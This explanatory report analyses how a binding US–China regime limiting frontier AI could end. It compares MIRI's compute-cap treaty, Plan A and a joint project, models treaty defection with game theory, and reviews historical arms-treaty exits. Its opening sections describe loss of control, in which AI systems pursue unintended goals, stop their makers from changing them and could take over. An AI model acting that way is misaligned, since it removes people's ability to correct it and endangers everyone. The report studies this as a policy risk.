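# How a cooperative regime for frontier AI could end, and whether any ending beats having no regime

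## What a cooperative regime would be, and what counts as its end

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at any given time. A small number of companies build them, and most of the leading ones are in the United States and China. No treaty limits how capable the systems may become. A cooperative regime would be a binding arrangement between states to limit or jointly control the development of these systems. Researchers have drafted several, some in great detail, but no government has adopted one.

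Such a regime could end in very different ways. Its members might loosen the limits on purpose because the danger had passed, or one of them might turn out to have been cheating for years in a hidden data centre. These endings have only one thing in common, which is that the regime no longer restrains frontier AI. Whether the attempt was worth making depends heavily on which ending comes. Judging that requires a picture of what the regime would control and what the world would have been like without it.

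### Why some researchers want joint control

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make one of the fullest cases for such a regime in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and they are concerned about superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A modern AI system gets its behaviour from an automated training process, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the system made a particular choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. A sufficiently capable system of this kind might pursue goals its makers never intended and prevent them from changing it. This is usually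 called loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against human interests in ways people can no longer correct.

The MIRI team thinks loss of control would plausibly mean human extinction, but their argument for a treaty doesn't depend on that being likely. They say even a 10% chance would far exceed the risk governments tolerate from, say, the nuclear industry. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. Opinions are weak evidence about a technology nobody has built, but the survey does show that the worry extends well beyond MIRI.

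Speed makes the problem worse. If AI systems took over AI research, each generation could help build a better successor, which could do the same faster. That would be an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. Scher and colleagues think AI might go from automating research to being substantially superhuman in months or a few years, and they cite independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. These forecasts vary widely, but if they are even roughly right, a government that waits to negotiate until superintelligence looks near will probably have waited too long. The MIRI treaty would therefore stop progress before AI can automate AI research.

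An intelligence explosion could also turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for the state or company holding it to overpower all rivals. A government that fears a rival will gain that advantage first has a reason to race, even if it is just as afraid of losing control of the machines, and a race leaves less time for safety work. Restraint by one party doesn't help much, because it mostly changes who is in front. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that under a US–China deal without worldwide enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. These estimates date from 2025, and the team admits that nobody knows how far the frontier is from superintelligence, but the point about restraint holds even if they are off by a good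 deal.

Rivals have little reason to trust each other's promises to stop unless they can check them, so every serious design relies on verification, the means by which members check that others keep the agreement. Verification is easier because training a frontier system takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which can be measured in operations or in numbers of specialised chips. The chips are expensive, a few firms make them, and frontier work needs thousands at once. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they have no similar way to track researchers' ideas, which is a problem for all of the designs below.

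Joint control has real drawbacks, many of which its advocates acknowledge. The MIRI team concedes that its treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, put sensitive information at risk through inspections, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Others who take the dangers seriously would prefer national licensing, early access to powerful AI for defenders, or having their own side race ahead while slowing its opponents.

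### Three designs

The MIRI treaty is a cap on compute. It counts the floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary steps of arithmetic, that go into training a model:

- Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below $10^{22}$ FLOP, a developer needs neither.

These thresholds are low. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about $5 \times 10^{24}$, so the ban would already have covered the training of models that anyone could download when the proposal came out. People could keep using existing models, but they couldn't train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious level because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. Negotiators or members could move the thresholds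 later.

A second limit applies to hardware. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. Suppose each chip manages about $10^{15}$ useful operations per second, roughly half its peak speed at 8-bit precision. A legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 could then reach the lower threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week, but would have to run continuously for about two years to reach the upper threshold of $10^{24}$.

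To find the chips, member states would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, measurements of power consumption, snap inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the monitored sites. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later take over some of the monitoring, for instance by distinguishing training a new model from running an existing one.

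None of that would be enough by itself, because models could still improve under a fixed cap. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a model trained at $10^{24}$ FLOP some years from now could be much stronger than one trained at that level today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan and looks like the hardest to verify.

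An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions. Both countries would also keep independent means of checking compliance. The treaty has no planned end date and would last until people can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. It would centralise the rules and much of the hardware, but nobody would build frontier AI, even jointly.

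Plan A is more permissive. The AI Futures Project, a research group that earlier wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*, and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal to track chips, monitor data centres and keep AI below a shared capability ceiling, which they raise over time. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies keep developing AI up to the ceiling, and each state regulates its own companies. The two governments have to agree on the ceiling and how to check it, but no common authority runs the laboratories.

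Plan A differs most clearly from the MIRI treaty in how it treats algorithms. It includes efforts to slow algorithmic progress, but it also relies on openness about research so that outsiders can judge whether systems are safe. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that publication is what drives the field, citing the freely published paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. On this view, any plan that lets researchers publish will eventually make public a learning method efficient enough to be dangerous on modest hardware. The Plan A side replies that restricting speech would damage public judgement of AI risks, but remains open to harsher measures if the political will appears. The scenario also sketches a stricter alternative, Plan S, which the project says might even be better than Plan A.

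Another participant would do the opposite, restricting the supply of compute tightly while letting algorithms improve, and guesses that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. If chips pile up while algorithms stand still, one good idea or one lifted restriction could release a lot of capability at once. Such unused potential, in chips or in known algorithms, is called an overhang. Which input a regime restricts helps determine what kind of overhang it leaves when it ends.

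The most centralised design is a single international project. Participating states would pool their talent and chips in one institution and forbid anyone else to develop frontier systems. Without that prohibition, the institution would be one more competitor to OpenAI and its Chinese rivals. The prohibition would also make the project a monopoly, so the partners would have to settle who directs it, who may use what it builds and who keeps the models if they fall out. They could wind it up once superintelligence exists or keep the monopoly indefinitely. Like the MIRI treaty, a joint project would need inspectors to confirm that prohibited activities are not happening, but its members would also have to govern the extremely powerful systems they develop in a shared building.

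### What exists in late 2026

The United States and China held a first round of talks on AI in September 2026, chaired by the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At a summit in Washington the same month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely except in vocabulary. The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, where the Chinese text uses "AI". So the American "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

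The two sides left most of the substance for later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that it expected the November round to take up these questions, along with a common grading of risks and a role for more countries. It also wanted consequences for a side that fails to report. Bessent had milder aims, saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the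 two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent reported the most concrete result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said he favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when a reporter asked what those would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident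 Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

The formal dialogue is separate from the leaders' meeting. UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed its next round for 27 November, and a Caixin commentary of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), described the round as still to come. No public account of a result has appeared since.

None of this places binding limits on AI development. Neither government has agreed to train smaller models, declare its chips or admit an inspector, and on 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding on military AI, but also that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military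 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will for their treaty is missing, and propose to build up to it in stages. A channel for incidents could conceivably become one of those stages, but its lapse now would not count as the end of a regime, because no regime exists yet.

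### The ways a regime could end

An exit is any way the regime stops constraining frontier AI, whether planned, lawful, secret or violent. Whether an exit has occurred depends on what happens to AI development, and the state of the treaty text can be a poor guide to that, as the right-hand column shows.

| Exit | What happens | The agreement on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Planned relaxation | Members loosen the limits because they have met a relaxation condition, a test they wrote into the agreement | In force, with weak limits or none |
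| Lawful withdrawal | A member leaves by the agreed procedure, or the agreement expires and nobody renews it | Over, or short of a member |
| Secret breakout | A member or an outsider makes a hidden dash for forbidden capabilities | In force, and others may still trust it |
| Open racing | Members drop the limits in plain sight and compete again | Repudiated or ignored |
| Destruction of compute | States wreck data centres or chip factories to stop or punish a violation; Plan A provides for this under the name Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD) | Probably broken |
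| War | Fighting, over AI or over something else, puts an end to inspections and cooperation | Suspended or void |
| Survival in name only | Meetings and inspections continue while dangerous development escapes the limits | In force |

Plan A's ceiling is meant to rise, so raising it is part of how the regime works. Planned relaxation ends the regime only when the remaining limits no longer hold anything back, and if the members judged their tests well, that is the ending they hoped for. Destroying compute would also end the regime. AI development might slow even more than it did under the agreement, at least until somebody rebuilds, but the agreement would no longer be the cause.

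One exit can also lead to another. A member might begin a breakout in secret, a rival might discover it and bomb the data centre, and a war might follow. Much would depend on the breakout time, the time from the start of the breakout to a dangerous capability, because the others would have only that long to notice and respond. The table separates these stages because events can stop at any of them, and a breakout that ends in renewed inspections leaves a very different world from one that ends in war.

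### What to compare an ending with

When deciding whether to make a regime at all, the right standard for judging an exit is the no-regime baseline. This is the world as it would have been at the same date if states had never made a regime, and states and companies had kept competing as they do now. The baseline can include domestic AI laws, voluntary pledges by companies and a working US–China hotline, but it has no binding limit on frontier AI.

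People easily confuse this comparison with one of two others. To see the difference using Plan A's dates, suppose states adopt the deal and it falls apart in 2035.

A collapse in 2035 should be compared with a 2035 that never had a deal, not with 2026. It looks frightening next to 2026 because both powers probably have many more chips, know more about AI, and trust each other less. But the chips and the knowledge would have grown without a deal too, possibly faster.

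The collapse is almost by definition a loss compared with the regime continuing as intended, because the world misses five more years of preparation and a superintelligence built under supervision in 2040. That comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to quit an existing regime, but it doesn't show whether the regime was worth starting.

It is unclear whether this outcome is better than having had no regime. By the scenario's dates, a world without the deal would have had superintelligence since 2030. Someone who expects an unrestrained race to end in loss of control should see the extra years as a large gain, even if the race then resumes. An optimist about the race would see them as years of lost medicine and growth. Both would also have to consider what happens after 2035, because an overhang might make the resumed race faster and more dangerous than the one the deal interrupted.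 If superintelligence would not have arrived before 2050 anyway, the regime would have restrained a danger that was not yet near, and the harm from a violent collapse would weigh heavily against it.

The baseline is thus a forecast, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about it. Part of the disagreement over cooperative regimes is about this forecast rather than about treaties. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but judge that risk smaller than the risk on the current trajectory. This is the right kind of comparison, and a critic can dispute either estimate.

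## Why a member would break the agreement

Most of the exits in the table start when a member decides it would do better outside the limits than inside them. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a simple way to study that decision. Nobody has measured what an AI treaty would be worth to Washington or Beijing, so the payoffs in the worked example below are illustrative and are there only to show which assumptions change the answer.

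### When there is always another round

Suppose two members choose each year whether to comply or to race. Each member's payoff for the year depends on both choices:

| | Other complies | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Member complies** | 3 | 0 |
| **Member races** | 5 | 1 |

Each member does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by complying. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the members played it only once, an unenforced promise to comply would be worthless.

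Playing it year after year allows a threat. Each member complies until the other cheats, and from then on it races forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Whether it deters depends on how much a member cares about the future, which the discount factor $\delta$ measures. With $\delta = 0.9$, a payoff next year counts for nine-tenths of the same payoff now. Complying forever is worth $3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots$, or $3/(1-\delta)$. Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later year. Compliance is at least as good when

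$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying through by $1-\delta$ gives $3 \ge 5 - 4\delta$, and therefore

$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham work through the same payoffs in their course slides, *Discounted Repeated Games*, and conclude that a player must care about tomorrow at least half as much as today.

Most governments would probably meet that threshold from one year to the next. But the calculation assumes that the other side notices cheating after one year. If cheating stays hidden for longer, the cheater collects 5 for longer, and the discount factor has to cover the whole delay. At 0.9 a year, inspectors could take six years to find cheating and the agreement would still deter it, because the factor for the whole delay is about 0.53. At seven years it falls to 0.48, which is too low.

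### When cheating can end the game

A threat of punishment works only if there is a next round in which to carry it out. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the RAND research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out that the standard repeated game leaves out a critical feature of the race. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to replace human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks, arrives only once, and the game then stops. Nobody can punish a cheater who has gained a decisive strategic advantage.

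Take $\delta = 0.9$ again. Permanent compliance is worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$. Cheating without winning is worth 5 now plus 9 for all the later years of racing, so 14. Now suppose the cheater has a probability $q$ of winning permanently, for a prize worth 100 in place of that 9. Cheating is then worth

$$5 + 100q + 9(1-q) = 14 + 91q$$

This passes 30 once $q$ exceeds 16/91, or about 0.18. A chance of victory of less than one in five is therefore enough to break an agreement that looked very safe, with a discount factor of 0.9 when 0.5 would have been enough.

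That assumes every win benefits the winner. Suppose instead that half of all wins end in loss of control, which the cheater values at −100. The good and bad outcomes cancel, so a win is worth zero on average and cheating is worth $14 - 9q$. Cheating is then never the better choice, however likely the cheater is to win. The table gives the chance of winning that a cheater would need under other beliefs.

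| Believed chance that a win ends in loss of control | Needed chance of winning, if loss of control is valued at −100 | Needed chance of winning, if valued at −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 18% |
| 5% | 20% | 44% |
| 10% | 23% | Cheating never pays |
| 25% | 39% | Cheating never pays |
| 50% | Cheating never pays | Cheating never pays |

A member's incentive to break the agreement also depends on how close AGI seems. In a second version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the two countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they already have. Abraham and colleagues find cooperation easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the ordinary returns then carry more weight. A treaty that works while superintelligence is far off could therefore fail as it gets close, even if the members themselves haven't changed. A plan whose ceiling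 rises, like Plan A, would bring its members nearer to that point than the MIRI treaty would. The result also requires ordinary returns to be higher when both countries hold back than when both accelerate, which seems doubtful for a technology that earns more as it improves.

### What leaders believe about losing control

The probabilities in the table are a leader's beliefs, and the real risk affects the decision only through those beliefs. A leader might put the chance of losing control at 5% and think it would be about as bad as winning would be good. That leader would cheat once the chance of victory reached 20%, compared with 18% for someone who ignored the danger entirely. With the same beliefs, the leader would make the same choice even if the real risk were 50%.

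Leaders of roughly this kind exist. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and say his administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share its makers' goals. They also expect policymakers who have never dealt with such a system to dismiss it as science fiction. A leader can also believe the danger is real and still take the risk. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. This fits the −100 column, where a 10% risk hardly changes the decision.

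Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, think that beliefs are moving in the right direction. They cite the open letters of 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. This is decent evidence that concern is spreading, but signing a declaration or opening an institute requires little sacrifice, so neither shows what a president would give up. Support inside governments can also reverse. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the Trump administration's drive to dismiss probationary staff affected most federal employees working on AI, including those working on AI safety.

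Company leaders sound more worried. An essay of August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more for an AI takeover, and argues that on their own estimates cooperation with China should be possible. Whether it is depends on how bad they think a takeover would be, as the 10% row shows. One commenter on the essay adds that early superintelligence could let an individual live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which makes winning look much better. In any case, laboratory heads won't decide whether a state keeps a treaty.

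The MIRI treaty might have to last for decades, so later governments that didn't sign it would have to keep to it. A government convinced of the danger could negotiate a strict treaty, then lose the next election to a party that isn't convinced. The treaty's success might make this more likely, because people who can't remember a disaster may take the danger less seriously. Rendall and colleagues see a similar effect with nuclear weapons, where decades without nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will never fail.

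### Greed and fear

The cheater described so far prefers winning to mutual restraint, but a member that prefers mutual restraint may also cheat because it expects the other side to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases rabbits goes hungry. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt has two stable outcomes, one in which both cooperate and one in which neither does. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), call it a trust dilemma and argue that it describes the race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

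The essay of August 2026 works out when one game turns into the other. Let a safe win be worth $W$ and a loss of control cost $D$, and let mutual restraint be worth nothing either way. Cheating on a partner who complies stops paying once the chance of losing control exceeds

$$\frac{W}{W+D}$$

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough for deterrence. Hunter Ash, a critic quoted in the essay, claimed that deterrence needs a probability "well north of 50%", which is about right only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. The essay also notes that the harm from losing to the rival doesn't appear in the formula, so fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

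This is correct, but fear of defeat strongly affects how much trust the members need. In the repeated game with $\delta = 0.9$ and no final victory, a member who complies while the other cheats loses one round and then joins the race, for a total of 9. Racing from the start against a cheater is worth 10. Since complying with a cheater loses only 1 and mutual compliance is worth 30, the member should keep complying unless it is about 94% sure that the other is cheating.

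Now suppose the mistake cannot be undone. Unanswered cheating always wins, half of wins end in loss of control, and the victim values either result, a rival's victory or loss of control, at −100. If both members race, they stay level. Cheating on an honest partner is now worth only 5, so neither member would cheat for gain. Yet a member should race as soon as it thinks there is more than a 19% chance that the other is cheating. A mistaken intelligence report could therefore end the treaty even if both governments want it to last.

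Roussel and colleagues find a wide zone of this kind in a more detailed model, published as a preprint. Two states each decide once whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In one case, the states are equally capable and the race is winner-takes-all, with capability largely determining who wins. Their formulas then make mutual racing the only stable outcome if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state would pause even if the other raced. Between those two thresholds, the outcome depends on trust.

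When one state is ahead, the one behind has more reason to cheat. By the same formulas, a front-runner with an 80% chance of winning an even contest would honour a mutual pause almost regardless of how bad a catastrophe would be, while the laggard would honour it only if a catastrophe were at least 3.1 times as bad as a win is good. In Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the pro-pause speaker argues that China has the stronger incentive to pause because it is losing. Both claims could be true, because a state that is behind gains by signing a deal that stops its rival, and once the rival has stopped, it also gains most from a secret sprint.

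### Whether fast detection removes the prize

A common reply is that this matters little if the other members notice the cheating quickly. A cheater caught within weeks has only a small lead, so its chance of winning is not much better than if everyone had raced openly. How long the other members have to react depends on the breakout time.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put numbers on this. The guarantees in question would come from a tamper-resistant security processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed or prevent it from running certain work. In their model, the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth $U$, and losing it is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. If a cheater wins the resulting race with probability $w$, and an uncontrolled race ends in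 catastrophe with probability $d$, cheating doesn't pay as long as

$$U(1-d)w < 1$$

They suggest $U = 1.5$ and $d = 0.1$ as reasonable values. The agreement then holds unless the first to cheat has at least a 74% chance of winning, and they think verification could detect cheating quickly enough to make such odds very unlikely. The 74% figure isn't comparable with the 18% in the earlier example, because here somebody always wins the race that follows, and the cheater has an even chance of winning it even if detection is instant.

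That even chance limits how much detection can do. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a leader who values winning more than about 2.2 times as much as the agreement will take a coin toss, so the agreement fails even if the inspectors miss nothing. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is sensitive to this value, and that a state which valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it somewhere between 2 and 10. They also say that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, which makes the gamble more tempting than it is in their model. Fast detection therefore removes the cheater's head start, but it leaves the cheater a chance of winning unless the other members can stop it as well as catch up with it. Some strategists think fear of a rival's breakthrough could even lead to preventive war.

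How members can respond to cheating also depends on what the chips do. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only report how they are used. They don't physically prevent a member from breaking the rules, but the others can drop their own restraint the same day one does. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and the rules change only when the required number of members sign an update with their cryptographic keys. No member can leave the restrictions on its own, but one that secretly finds a way around the locks can race ahead while everyone else's chips are still restricted, and it could withhold its signature to keep them that way. A single software flaw might unlock a huge number of its chips at once.

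Aarne and Petrie therefore think the agreement that either side can switch off would probably be more stable. The exception, which they consider implausible at present, is a case where a few hours of rule-breaking would be enough for a decisive move and a quick response would come too late.

Verification alone has a drawback if the agreement ends anyway. Members keep large stocks of unrestricted chips, all of which become available for dangerous work at once. Fixed rules would slow the collapse. Verification alone may therefore end worse, even though it gives members the least reason to leave. Aarne and Petrie note that the prospect of a dangerous race after the agreement ends might help keep members in the agreement, but only those who believe in the danger.

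Real violations would also be less clear-cut than those in the models. A member might refuse one inspection, or report that some chips have gone missing. Applying a grim trigger to every such incident would destroy the treaty by accident, but never applying it would invite cheating. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could recover from a small violation if the offender accepted more intrusive inspections for a while. But finding one secret data centre would make everyone wonder how many others there were.

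### The claim that a pause is impossible

The serious proposals are for a mutual, monitored halt, and the strongest objection to them is that a member might join and then cheat. Some opponents argue instead that a country will lose if it stops while its rival continues. Alexander's dialogue makes fun of this objection because hardly anyone proposes stopping alone.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay by someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, develops that objection further than most. It argues that a pause is a dominated strategy, which means that complying is worse than defecting whatever the other side does. The case has four parts:

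- The game ends when somebody reaches a level of capability that the others can't match.
- Nobody can verify compliance, because forbidden research can look exactly like ordinary or safety research until it crosses the line.
- Since nobody knows the odds of secret cheating, a government should choose the action it could least regret. Pausing risks permanent subordination, while getting caught cheating brings only a limited penalty.
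- Uncertainty therefore favours racing, because a pausing state would need to be nearly certain that its rival is honest.

Repeated cooperation does not require a positive chance that the game continues forever, contrary to the essay's claim. A game with a 10% chance of stopping each year for outside reasons will certainly stop some day, but for the players this works just like a discount factor of 0.9, and the grim trigger still deters defection. The essay also makes a better point, which is that in this case a player chooses to end the game because it gains from doing so.

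Defecting may not benefit a state, though. A commenter on the essay replies that the AIs might win instead of any country, so a defector can lose along with everyone else. A pause gives people time to improve the chance that any human wins, and a state that understands this has no reason to cheat early. The author answers that the prize then becomes a lottery and that the verification problem remains. This answer weakens the case for cheating considerably, because if the lottery is bad enough, cheating on an honest partner is worse than complying, and complying is then not a dominated strategy.

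The regret argument also changes when loss of control is possible. With the numbers from the stag hunt, a member who complies while the rival wins gets −100 where racing would have given 10, a regret of 110. A member who cheats on an honest partner and loses control gets 5 − 100, or −95, where complying would have given 30, a regret of 125. The rule now narrowly recommends complying, though a leader who feared defeat somewhat more would get the opposite recommendation. The regret argument therefore can't show that a pause is irrational for every leader.

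The essay is strongest on verification. The commenter suggests a crude but effective check, a ban on building very advanced chip factories and giant data centres, which are hard to hide. The author accepts that this is easier to monitor than software, but points out that the danger lies in capability, for which compute is only a proxy. The MIRI treaty's research ban is meant to close that gap, but the ban is itself hard to verify because, as the essay argues, forbidden research can look ordinary.

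The author also worries that because a pause holds back cautious governments, the ones that break it are likely to be those least afraid of losing control, and they would probably cut the most corners on safety. The worked example supports this, since the leaders with the lowest estimates of the danger will cheat for the smallest chance of winning. Inspections that would deter a typical member may therefore be too weak, because the regime has to deter its least worried member too.

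## Lawful exits: expiry, withdrawal and planned relaxation

A member can escape the limits without cheating. Most treaties let a state leave if it gives notice, and some expire on a set date. These exits happen openly, so the other members at least know that the limits are ending. In a better kind of lawful ending, the members loosen the limits together because AI has become safer to build.

### How a state leaves a treaty

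The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules for ending or leaving a treaty. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much of the convention as customary law. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how a treaty capping AI should end and quotes three of the convention's articles.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty in whatever way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 lets a state leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the state must give at least 12 months' notice.

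Article 62 lets a state withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties didn't foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks this might happen if a country outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That seems doubtful, because anyone drafting such a treaty would foresee an outsider catching up, and the MIRI treaty has provisions for it. The outsider's progress would also make the members' obligations more painful to keep without changing what they are.

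A state that wants a reliable way out needs one in the treaty text. Arms-control treaties often have a clause that lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state has to give notice and usually has to explain its decision. The other members can dispute its reasons or refuse to recognise the withdrawal, but the clause gives them no veto.

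Treaties differ on whether members can leave or suspend their obligations during a war. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons keeps a member at war bound until its war is over, even if it has already given notice of withdrawal. But the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let a power at war suspend most of its obligations while the fighting lasted.

### How four arms treaties ended

| Treaty | Exit clause | Exit | What followed |
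|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | In force until 31 December 1936 and then until two years after any member gave notice, with no reason required | Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone two years later | New American battleships from 1937, a naval race, and war in the Pacific |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited duration, with withdrawal for extraordinary events on six months' notice | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 | Russia dropped START II, a treaty on offensive weapons, though the two countries had just signed another one |
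| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, 1968) | Initially 25 years, later unlimited, with withdrawal for extraordinary events on three months' notice | North Korea gave notice in 1993, reversed it in time, and withdrew in 2003 | A nuclear test in 2006, UN sanctions, and a continuing dispute over whether the withdrawal was valid |
| New START (2010) | Ten years and one extension of up to five, with withdrawal for extraordinary events on three months' notice | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 | No limit on American or Russian strategic weapons, and no replacement so far |

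Finke's account differs from the treaty texts in two places. He says Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the naval treaty was then not yet 13 years old. He also gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three.

In the first row of the table, a war followed a withdrawal, but much of the trouble came before the withdrawal. The treaty fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3, and a faction of Japanese admirals wanted to overturn the ratio from the start. A history from the U.S. Naval Institute describes how this faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters from positions of influence. By the end of 1934, Japan had also invaded Manchuria and walked out of the League of Nations. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*,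 argues that leaving was rational for the navy as an institution. He faults civilian leaders for letting the navy's view prevail over diplomacy, and traces that failure to flaws in the Japanese state dating from the nineteenth century.

The American build-up had started too. Earlier in 1934, Congress approved more than a hundred ships and more than a thousand aircraft over eight years. *1938 Come Again*, a National Interest opinion piece in favour of naval rearmament, points out that the law only let the navy grow to the treaty's limits. So the expansion could have gone ahead even if Japan had stayed in the treaty.

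Japan's exit removed the limits on battleships and on fortified island bases in the Pacific. In late 1937, within a year of the expiry, the United States laid down its first new battleship since before the treaty. Fatton calls Japan's rejection of arms control a decisive step toward the Pacific War, and it may well have been one, since it freed each navy to build what the other most feared. But Japan would still have been a dangerous neighbour if it had stayed in the treaty under the same admirals.

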